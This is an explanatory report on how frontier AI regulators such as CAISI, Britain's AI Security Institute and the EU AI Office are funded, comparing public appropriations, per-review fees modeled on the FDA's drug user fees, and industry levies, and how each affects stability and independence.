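# Paying for AI regulators: public budgets, review fees and industry levies

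## Who pays, how the charge is set, and who controls the spending

A frontier AI regulator is a public body that checks the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, for dangers to the public. Several governments have bodies that do part of this work. Some only test models, by agreement with the developers, while others administer a law. Their annual funding can come from the general public budget, from fees that developers pay for each review, or from levies on large developers as a class. The source of funding affects how much a regulator can do and who can put pressure on it.

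Skilled staff are the scarcest resource such a body has to pay for. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly found in private companies, so a public tester has to compete for staff with the firms it tests. It also needs computing power, because testers have to run a model many times, often on long tasks. AI agents, which carry out many steps without a human prompt, add to the work. Checking only the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way, as the researcher Sayash Kapoor explains in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so a person or an automated system has to review every step.

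Nguyen and colleagues argue that a body with access to unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, and that some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. Secure rooms and cleared staff cost money even in months when no new model arrives. So does monitoring models after release, which the same article recommends because a certificate does not stay valid when the system changes. Much of the expense is therefore for standing capacity, which a charge per review is rather poorly suited to fund.

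### How the main bodies get their money now

Three of the four best-known bodies are funded by general public money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Congress directed "up to $10,000,000" to it for fiscal 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose research spending plans (DSIT, 2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and draws on the EU budget. The exception is New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the state's Department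 of Financial Services and implements the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review lists assessment payments among the matters that need developers' attention.

CAISI now appears on its official site as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center still has no power to compel anyone; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

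The American figure is worded as "up to", so NIST could spend less on CAISI and still comply. The same directions require NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on its wider AI research. NIST received $1.847 billion in total that year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, so CAISI's maximum is about half of one percent of NIST's budget. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That ratio looks right for the £60 million baseline, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations. The October addition alone is twice a year's baseline, so the gap will probably widen soon.

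Companies can also contribute in kind. HM Treasury announced that Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate public body and not a regulator, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the credits are valued at list price, they presumably cost the companies much less than that to provide.

### Three questions inside "industry funding"

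In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees US brokerage firms. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the proposal leaves open how the body would be financed. Industry funding settles who pays, but not how much each company owes or who decides what the body may spend, and those two questions cause most of the difficulty.

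If taxpayers do not fund an AI regulator, firms can pay for it in two ways. A *review fee* is a charge a developer pays when it submits a model or a safety document for review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects one when a company applies to market a new drug. A *levy*, which American statutes often call an assessment, is a compulsory periodic charge on every firm in a defined class, whether or not it submits anything. Every federal credit union pays one each year to the National Credit Union Administration.

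The term "user fee" is used inconsistently. *User Fee Programs* (Lietzan, 2023), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, applies it to both payments for a service and periodic charges. The FDA does the same, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses "user fee" only for payments for a service and calls the periodic charge an "annual fee". By Lietzan's count, federal user fees of every sort brought in $571.6 billion in fiscal 2022, more than three times the figure twenty years earlier. The total shows that charging users is an ordinary way to finance American government, but it reveals little about regulators in particular because it includes postage stamps and tickets to Yellowstone.

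It is less obvious that a developer "uses" a safety regulator in the way a visitor uses Yellowstone, since the developer gets little from an inspection beyond the inspection itself. The Administrative Conference addressed this problem in a 1987 recommendation. According to Lietzan, it concluded that an inspection can count as a benefit to the payer if it gives the payer an advantage or reduces the costs or risks the payer imposes on others. That reasoning fits frontier AI fairly well. Under the same recommendation, fees need not cover the whole cost where the general public also benefits significantly, which is a principled reason to combine charges with some public money.

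The second question is how to calculate each payer's share. Under *cost recovery*, the regulator sets charges so that total receipts match what it spends on the regulated firms. A levy also needs a *charge base*, the quantity by which it is divided among payers, such as revenue, computing spend or simply the number of firms. The arithmetic is short:

a firm's levy = the regulator's cost × (the firm's charge base ÷ the sum of all firms' charge bases)

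Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator spends $40 million a year overseeing four developers, which earn 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of their combined revenue. If the cost is split equally, each pays $10 million. If it is split by revenue, they pay $20 million, $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. Suppose the largest firm then leaves the regulated class, perhaps because it stops training frontier models. Under cost recovery, the regulator still collects $40 million, but the three remaining firms owe $20 million, $12 million and $8 million, twice what they owed before. If the law had instead fixed the levy as a percentage of revenue, their bills would stay the same and the regulator would lose half its income. One credit union's departure barely affects the others' bills because thousands share their regulator's costs, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers.

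The third question, who decides what may be spent, gets the least attention. An *appropriation* is a legislature's decision, usually annual, that lets an agency spend a stated sum. An *authorization* is a law that permits a programme and names a funding level but provides no money without an appropriation. News reports often confuse the two. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, CAISI would have a firmer legal footing but would get no extra money until Congress appropriated it.

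A legislature can still control an agency's spending when firms pay fees to fund it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, including $12 million from customer fees that the agency keeps. Congress still sets the amount. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a larger example, collects fees on securities trades but spends what Congress approves. FINRA, by contrast, sets its members' fees and spends the proceeds itself, under SEC supervision.

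| Body | Who pays | How the charge is set | Who decides the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Taxpayers | No charge | Congress, year by year |
| FDA (drug reviews) | Drug companies, alongside taxpayers | A fee per application, plus annual fees | Congress, through appropriations |
| SEC | Exchanges, for the trades they handle | A rate on the value of sales | Congress, year by year |
| National Credit Union Administration | Every federal credit union | An annual fee that rises with assets | The agency's own board |
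| FINRA | Member brokerage firms | A fee schedule FINRA writes, under SEC supervision | FINRA's own board |

Who pays for a regulator, how the charge is set, and who controls the spending are separate questions, and almost any answer to one can be combined with almost any answer to another. The SEC and FINRA both get money from the securities industry, but a member of Congress can threaten the SEC's budget directly and FINRA's only indirectly. A proposal to "make the labs pay" for AI oversight addresses only the first question.

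### Four tests for a funding source

*Stability* means that the money arrives on time and in roughly the planned amount each year. Appropriations can arrive late. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. Revenue from review fees falls when fewer applications come in, and for that reason Lietzan suggests that some fee-funded agencies build up a reserve.

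*Scale* is whether the total is enough for the job and can grow as the job grows. A source can be stable but far too small, such as one that provides ten million dollars every year until 2040.

A regulator has *independence from politicians* if elected officials and their appointees cannot use its budget to reward or punish it. It has *independence from paying firms* if those firms cannot do so either. *Payer leverage* is a paying firm's ability to influence a regulator because the firm's payments can rise, fall or stop. *Regulatory capture* is a regulator's drift toward serving the firms it oversees. Payer leverage is one route to capture, but others involve no payment. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who fears losing access to the next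 model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if taxpayers pay the tester's full salary.

A regulator can have one kind of independence without the other, because one that stops relying on one source of money usually comes to rely on another. For example, a regulator might be about to publish a damaging finding about the country's largest developer. If the regulator is funded by appropriations, the developer can't withhold payment, but it can complain to a friendly committee chairman, who can cut the regulator's budget next year. If the regulator is funded by fees from firms that join voluntarily, the chairman has much less leverage, but the developer can leave and stop paying.

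When a statute requires every large developer to pay by a set formula, a firm cannot punish the regulator by withholding money. If Congress still decides the spending, politicians keep their influence over the regulator. If the regulator can spend the receipts itself, neither firms nor politicians can quickly put financial pressure on it, even when it is wasteful or wrong. Annual budget fights hold a regulator accountable, if crudely, so a regulator free of them needs some other form of accountability.

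A regulator can also face political interference and industry influence at the same time. Critics of CAISI's recent treatment told the Associated Press that the executive branch might be politicizing its decisions and that officials might mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. No developer pays CAISI, so any such deference must come through politics. Companies also lobby over public budgets. The same article reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* calls the extra money for the AI Security Institute a "welcome win" because the trade association had asked for it. Such lobbying is hardly capture and may be sincere, but an institute that owes part of its growth to industry support is a little less insulated from that industry than the phrase "public budget" suggests.

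Politicians also have ways to control CAISI other than its budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center stopped publishing its evaluations. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. None of this required changing the $10 million, and a levy would not have prevented it unless the law that created the levy also protected the director's job. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. If they are right, CAISI would grow by giving up some of its independence from politicians.

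## Funding from the general budget

Unless a law provides another source, a public regulator gets its money from the general budget, which the government funds through taxes and borrowing. In the United States, that money reaches an agency only after several decisions by different people. If one of those decisions is late, the agency operates on last year's funding or, in a shutdown, may have to send staff home.

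### From authorization to money in hand

The authorization usually comes first. A committee that specializes in the subject writes it (for CAISI, the House Science Committee). The Appropriations Committee decides how much money to provide, and it doesn't have to provide the amount the first committee intended.

An agency has to ask for money long before it can spend any. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows that in June 2026 the agency was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, while Congress was still working on fiscal 2027. NIST first settles its figures with the Commerce Department, which takes them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Fiscal 2028 ends in September 2028, so NIST had to guess what testing a frontier model would cost more than two years ahead.

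After the president sends the request to Congress, committees in each chamber draft twelve spending bills, and the House and Senate must agree on a single text of each. According to NIST, the funds arrive only after the president has signed, the agency has drafted a spending plan, the Commerce Department and OMB have reviewed it, and Congress has approved it. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but in late March 2026 Gates and Szakal's earlier *NIST Budget Update* (2026) still listed that year's plan as under review in the executive branch.

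If Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it can pass a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending for a few weeks or months, largely at the previous year's rate. Without one, agencies that lack an appropriation shut down. President Trump signed a stopgap on September 2, 2026 that runs through December 11, and by November 30 none of the twelve bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap until "sometime in February or March", according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

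Stopgaps are hardest on small agencies that are supposed to grow. NIST budgets CAISI at $11 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027. If Congress approved the full request only after a stopgap lasting through March 31, CAISI could spend about $5.5 million in the first half of the year and would have $22.5 million for the second half, four times the earlier rate. It would then have to recruit staff and sign contracts in a hurry.

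Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap funding bill. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's summary of OMB's latest list, mentions $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense project. CAISI is not among the items Akin names.

Hiring suffers first under stopgap funding. The administration's request includes 34 new positions in NIST's AI work, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The agency can't count on the money for those positions during a stopgap, so it has to delay job offers, and a specialist who also has an offer from a developer probably won't wait.

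Computing contracts raise a different problem, because federal law generally forbids an agency to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. Suppose CAISI wanted to reserve computing power for three years at a hypothetical $5 million a year. It would have to set aside $15 million at the start, more than its whole budget for 2026. It could instead sign for one year with options to renew, but a supplier would then have less reason to offer a good price. NIST has some protection because its main research account carries unspent money forward. The account entered fiscal 2026 with about $81 million uncommitted. NIST can therefore still spend a late appropriation after the year ends, but it can't recover the months spent waiting.

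In a shutdown, an agency without an appropriation keeps the staff it needs to protect life and property, usually without pay until the shutdown ends, and sends most of the others home. Most hiring also stops. NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown* reports that the shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 lasted 43 days, the longest full shutdown in American history. A 76-day partial shutdown in 2026 affected only the Department of Homeland Security. If funding lapses again after December 11, it will be the third lapse of the year. CAISI's voluntary testing might not count as protecting life and property, and developers don't pause releases during a shutdown, so a model could come out while the federal testers are at home.

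### CAISI's budget, year by year

Congress did not finish its regular spending bills for fiscal 2025 and used a stopgap bill for the whole year. Gates and Szakal put funding for NIST's laboratory programs at $857.2 million that year, with no separate line for the center, which began the year as the AI Safety Institute.

The "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal 2026 comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law, as Federal Budget IQ notes. Agencies normally follow such statements but are not legally bound by them. That may be why NIST's own figure for the center is $1 million higher.

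| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No separate line in NIST's summary | Full-year stopgap |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress's direction to NIST |
| 2026 | $11 million | NIST's own budget figure |
| 2027 | $28 million | Administration's request |
| 2027, through December 11 | Roughly the 2026 rate | Stopgap in force |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorization in a House Science Committee bill |
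| 2027 to 2029 | $100 million a year | Authorization in the Great American AI Act discussion draft |

Only the 2026 rows and the stopgap show money the center could spend. The $28 million would be a large increase. Under the request, NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, and the whole increase would go to CAISI. That $17 million comes to $500,000 for each of the 34 new positions, far more than a federal salary, so a good part of it is presumably for computing and contracts.

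The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1.847 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from one-time projects that members of Congress had added for particular recipients. The rest includes real reductions, such as $29.5 million from quantum research and $20.4 million from biotechnology. The House committee's version would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, 14 percent less than in 2026. If CAISI grows while the laboratory budget shrinks, other programs will lose money, and their supporters in Congress will have a reason to oppose CAISI's growth.

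### Why an authorized sum may never arrive

The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). That is about nine times what NIST budgeted for the center in 2026. The center would also have far more to do, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give its director more than a dozen duties, from evaluating American and foreign AI systems to setting up test environments with allies. CAISI would also license the private auditors that large developers would have to hire.

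The draft authorizes nothing until it becomes law, and ArentFox Schiff reports that many observers doubt it will get out of committee. The first of the three years it covers has already begun, so if Congress passed it unchanged in the spring of 2027, it would authorize $100 million for a year that was half over.

Even then, the appropriators would have to find the money within a fixed total, which the center shares with the FBI, NASA and the weather service. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarizes a draft bill worth $81.1 billion, of which $100 million would be about an eighth of one percent. Congress could easily afford that, but an authorization would give the center no better claim on the money than the hundreds of other programs that have one.

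An authorization can also hold a budget down. The House Science Committee's narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year, $8 million less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027. House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized level, although the House often waives them. A low authorization could therefore give opponents of a bigger budget an argument they don't have now.

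Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed, so the proposed budget stayed at $20 million. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill.

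In July 2026 Obernolte followed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would give much of the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Developers would bear part of the cost, since each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with its own safety framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could otherwise have a financial interest in the other. Licensed verification organizations would also assess the very largest developers, and these organizations would have to disclose their funding sources and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry.

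Private audits would save the government some money, but the Under Secretary would still have to license the verification organizations and process their reports securely. The bill would also require three sets of regulations within 180 days of becoming law, whether or not Congress had funded the work. They would cover developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the kinds of changes to a model that require a new assessment. If the bill passed during a stopgap budget and Congress provided no money with it, the department would probably have to borrow staff from other programs to meet the deadline.

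### Longer commitments in Britain and the EU

British departments plan their spending several years ahead. The AI Security Institute's budget is £60 million a year, or £240 million over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The Treasury has since added £120 million, which would increase that total by half if the institute spends all of it in the same period. Parliament still approves spending annually, but a government with a majority rarely loses those votes, and departments don't shut down when a budget is late. The institute can therefore offer a three-year job or sign a three-year computing contract with some confidence.

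A long settlement can also keep a budget flat. The £60 million baseline is 9 percent below the 2025/26 budget of £66 million, and inflation will reduce the baseline's value each year. The institute's budget grew only because ministers chose to increase it, and later ministers can cut it because a spending plan is not law.

The EU AI Office depends on an even longer cycle. The EU sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027, and agrees an annual budget within them. Within the Commission, the office competes with other priorities for staff and money. If the annual budget is late, EU law lets the institutions keep spending each month up to about a twelfth of the previous year's budget. This works rather like an automatic continuing resolution. It can delay the office's growth, but it doesn't furlough staff. Shutdowns therefore result from American budget law, and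 Congress could remove the risk without charging developers.

Australia has yet to decide who will pay for its planned AI safety regulator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator on November 10, 2026, while his government was still writing the legislation to create it. According to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), companies will have to report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models, and the regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties". The article gives no budget or funding source. The evaluations alone could be expensive, so it will matter a good deal whether taxpayers or developers pay.

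### The case for public money

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can be shut out of it. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident fits the definition well. If a regulator stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, everyone is safer, including people who never paid for the regulator and never used the model. Private buyers tend to pay too little for public goods, so governments usually fund them through taxes.

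This is a good argument for compulsory funding, but it doesn't show that taxpayers should pay the full cost. Developers profit from the models and create the risk, and a compulsory charge on them would fund the same public good. The argument for general taxation is stronger for work that no particular developer makes necessary, such as research on testing methods or studies of foreign models.

Public funding also means that a regulator has no paying firm to please and that elected officials have to defend its budget in the open. This accountability is part of the appeal of a recent proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a surveillance system that collects comprehensive data on US market events for insider trading cases and other investigations. An organization overseen by the industry-funded FINRA operates the system, and exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for it. On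 November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control, CNA reported. Exchanges and brokers would still collect the data but would report it to the SEC or a body it chose. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that the change would make the system "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs".

This kind of accountability makes funding less secure. If the SEC pays for the surveillance system from its own budget, the system's funding will depend on an annual vote, and a government shutdown could interrupt it. Trading would continue during the shutdown because the exchanges are private businesses. An AI regulator with a system for monitoring released models would face a similar risk.

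### The case against

Congress can raise an agency's budget quickly when it wants to. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls and belongs to the same department as CAISI, had $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to MeriTalk. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would give it $414.2 million, a 76 percent increase, and the administration had asked for even more. CAISI's $11 million is good evidence for the most common complaint about public budgets, that they grow too slowly, but the obstacle for an AI regulator is less the budget process itself than the need to be a priority for both Congress and the White House in the same year.

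Priorities also change. In their June presentation, Gates and Szakal justified the larger CAISI budget partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The center's priorities also include testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but a center funded on those terms has a reason to put competition with China first. A regulator can also lose money over something it had no part in. MeriTalk reports that the administration defended its cut to NIST by accusing the agency of pursuing "a radical climate agenda", which has nothing to do with AI testing. CAISI escaped that cut because the administration favored it this year.

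The White House can sometimes hold back money even after Congress has approved it. In a *pocket rescission*, the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress has to act. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats due to lead the appropriations committees from January 2027, both consider the practice illegal. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects them to insist on limits. NIST's research money is less exposed because it can carry over into the next year. Congress has sometimes exempted a regulator's funding from annual votes, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

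Lobbyists can also influence a public budget, and OpenAI is not alone in asking for more money for CAISI. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organizations sent a public letter to the House members in charge of NIST's budget, asking for more money for the agency and for CAISI. The signatories included universities, safety groups, the business software company Workday and a software trade association. No leading frontier developer signed in its own name. A developer that wanted a smaller budget would hardly need to write such a letter, because while a stopgap is in force, CAISI's budget stays roughly where it is unless someone persuades Congress to raise it.

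## Fees for each review, on the model of drug user fees

In the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue drug applications. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992 so that the agency could charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers. In exchange, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, the agency agreed to meet specific performance goals. PDUFA now brings in about $1.5 billion a year. The law requires four-fifths of the money to come from annual fees on drugs that the FDA has already approved, so most of it does not come from charges for individual reviews.

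### How the FDA calculates its fees

A company pays a review fee, called an application fee, when it asks the FDA to approve a new drug. For fiscal 2027 the fee is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. After approval, the company also pays a program fee, which works more like a levy. It is currently $416,857 a year for each strength of the drug the company sells, up to five per application.

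Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, the FDA first works out its target revenue for the year and only then the individual fees. It starts from the previous year's target, without certain one-off items, and adds inflation, the cost of new staff, and any extra money it needs for a growing workload or a thin reserve. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the steps for that year:

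| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from 2025 | $1,434.38 million |
| Inflation at 5.03 percent | $72.17 million |
| Hiring and retention of specialists | $4.00 million |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| New positions agreed at the last renewal | $4.86 million |
| Top-up of the reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs listed in the statute | $40.63 million |
| Target revenue | $1,556.04 million |

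Application fees must supply 20 percent of the target and program fees 80 percent. The FDA divides each share by the number of payments it expects:

application fee = $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 applications ≈ $4.68 million

program fee = $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 products ≈ $442,000

The figure of 66.469 is a ten-year average of the applications that paid, with those that needed no clinical data counted as half. The annual number varies widely, and fell 43 percent from 78.9 in 2021 to 45.1 in 2022. In fiscal 2023, application fees raised $160 million, about $102 million less than their share of the target, according to figures in the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*. Total fees were still less than 4 percent below target, because program fees exceeded their share by $53 million.

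The FDA caused part of that shortfall. When it set fees for 2023 and 2024, it forgot to subtract refunds from its historical count of applications, so it divided by too large a number and charged too little. According to Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees*, staffing changes and missing documentation led to the mistake, which probably saved companies hundreds of thousands of dollars per application.

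The law also requires the FDA to keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs. If the reserve is too small, the FDA has to raise fees, and if it is too large, the FDA has to lower them. It probably had to lower them for 2027, since it had spent less than planned on contracts and other operating costs in fiscal 2025, expected its payroll to shrink in 2026, and forecast a reserve well above the maximum. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the 2027 rates fell by 1.7 percent for applications and 5.7 percent for program fees, even though the base revenue rose by almost 6 percent. The FDA also hired slowly, filling only 24 of the 82 new PDUFA positions it had planned to fill in 2025. An AI regulator that competes with developers for the same specialists could easily have the same trouble using fee money to hire staff.

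The FDA pools the application fees it collects, so a company's fee doesn't pay specifically for the review of its own drug. The agency describes it as "not a fee for service". It spends the pool on reviews, meetings with companies, inspections before approval, and the tracking of side effects after a drug goes on sale. It may not spend the fees on some related work, including the review of advertisements for drugs already on the market. Total fees may not exceed the cost of the review process, so PDUFA is a form of cost recovery in which taxpayers cover part of the cost.

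Some applicants pay nothing. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting its affiliates, and no approved drug on the market gets its first application fee waived. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and the FDA can waive fees that would be a significant barrier to innovation. The FDA divides its revenue target only among the applications it expects to charge for, so the companies that pay also cover the free reviews.

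### What Congress still controls

Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug review. In fiscal 2025 the agency spent $1.36 billion in fees and about $399 million in appropriated money on drug review, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, so fees covered roughly 77 percent. User fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's whole budget, RAPS reported.

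Congress meant the fees to supplement public money, so it set two minimums for public funding, both based on 1997 levels adjusted for inflation. The FDA must refund the fees if its general appropriation for salaries and expenses falls below the 1997 level. It also can't spend the fees unless it puts at least as much public money into drug review as it did in 1997, though the law allows a small shortfall. If budget cuts took public funding below either minimum, the agency would lose the fees too, which gives drug companies a reason to defend its public budget.

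The first floor is now very low. In 2025 it was $1.59 billion and the general appropriation was $3.52 billion, so Congress could have cut the appropriation by more than half before the rule applied. The second floor is tighter, at $288 million compared with the $399 million the FDA spent. The FDA warns that when money is short it may have to reduce other activities to meet this floor, so the rule can protect drug review by taking money from work such as food safety.

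A floor for an AI regulator would need to start at a sensible level. If Congress set it at CAISI's 2026 budget of $11 million, and the regulator cost $60 million a year, developers could pay more than four-fifths of the bill without any breach of the rule.

The FDA also needs an appropriations act before it can collect and spend the fees. From 1998 to 2009 it sometimes collected more than Congress had specified, and $78.9 million of the excess is still in its accounts because the agency has no clear authority to spend it. Congress has since changed the wording so that any excess counts as appropriated. Program fees are due on October 1 or the first business day after Congress passes an act allowing the FDA to collect them, whichever is later, so a shutdown can delay most of the year's revenue. The reserve lets drug reviewers keep working in the meantime, which makes PDUFA funding more reliable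 than an ordinary appropriation, though it still depends on one.

### The renewal due in 2027

PDUFA lasts only five years at a time. The current version expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting fees after that, according to its *PDUFA VIII*.

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over both the fees and the performance goals, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The result is a *commitment letter* listing what the agency will do with the money. The best-known goals are to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. There is a large literature on whether these deadlines made reviews faster or less careful.

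The FDA published the proposed commitment letter for fiscal 2028 through 2032 on August 14, 2026, and took comments until October 16, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The draft would let the agency extend a deadline once at its discretion but otherwise changes little about the timetable. *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology trade association BIO, describes the draft as keeping the existing timelines and metrics and adding outside assessments of why some applications succeed in the first round of review and others don't. The health secretary must send the agreement to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Congress then has about eight months to pass a bill.

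Patients and the public can comment, but they have a smaller role in the negotiations. FDA minutes record that when the negotiations closed, patient and consumer groups asked whether the agency would publish the proposed changes to the statute as well as the letter. The FDA agreed only to consider it. Under an AI version of this process, the regulator would negotiate with a handful of developers every five years, with most of its budget due to expire.

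### AI proposals that borrow from drug regulation

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes the comparison with drug user fees directly in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief proposes turning the former US AI Safety Institute into an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, led by a bipartisan panel of commissioners. The agency "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it", which ControlAI expects to "ensure prompt regulatory action", an argument close to the original one for PDUFA.

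ControlAI gives no fee rates, but its plan would require three kinds of license, each of which could carry a fee. Developers would need a license to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model. Data centers would need one if they were capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, roughly the capacity of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would also need a license, with automatic approval for products similar to ones already licensed. Charging data centers and application companies as well as frontier developers would spread the cost over far more firms, but the agency would have to process many more licenses.

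The brief's link to the FDA leads to the program for generic drugs, which has its own fee law and may be the better model. Generic-drug makers pay an annual fee based on company size. For fiscal 2027, RAPS lists $1,927,291 for a large firm and $192,729 for a small one. Factories pay annual fees too. A frontier developer may sell only a few models, so charging the company is easier to administer than charging for each product.

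*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed approval process, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a very large training run would first need permission to start. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, the regulator would check the results, and a successful model would get a document stating how the developer may deploy it. The regulator could charge a fee at any of these stages. A fee at the first stage would raise money before testing starts and also apply to models that are never released.

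Developers of the most capable models could probably afford review fees. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training such a model at over $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion by 2027. A $3 million review would be 3 percent of the first figure and 0.3 percent of the second.

Early drafts of SB 1047, the California frontier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge developers a fee for submitting a safety certification. The fees could not have exceeded the reasonable cost of running the program, and the division would have needed an appropriation to spend them. Lawmakers removed the division before passing the bill.

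Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act takes banking as its model. She released it as a framework in October 2026 and has not yet introduced a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter and have to renew it every ten years. Charter fees would fund a new National AI Charter Authority, which would oversee compliance and manage federal testing.

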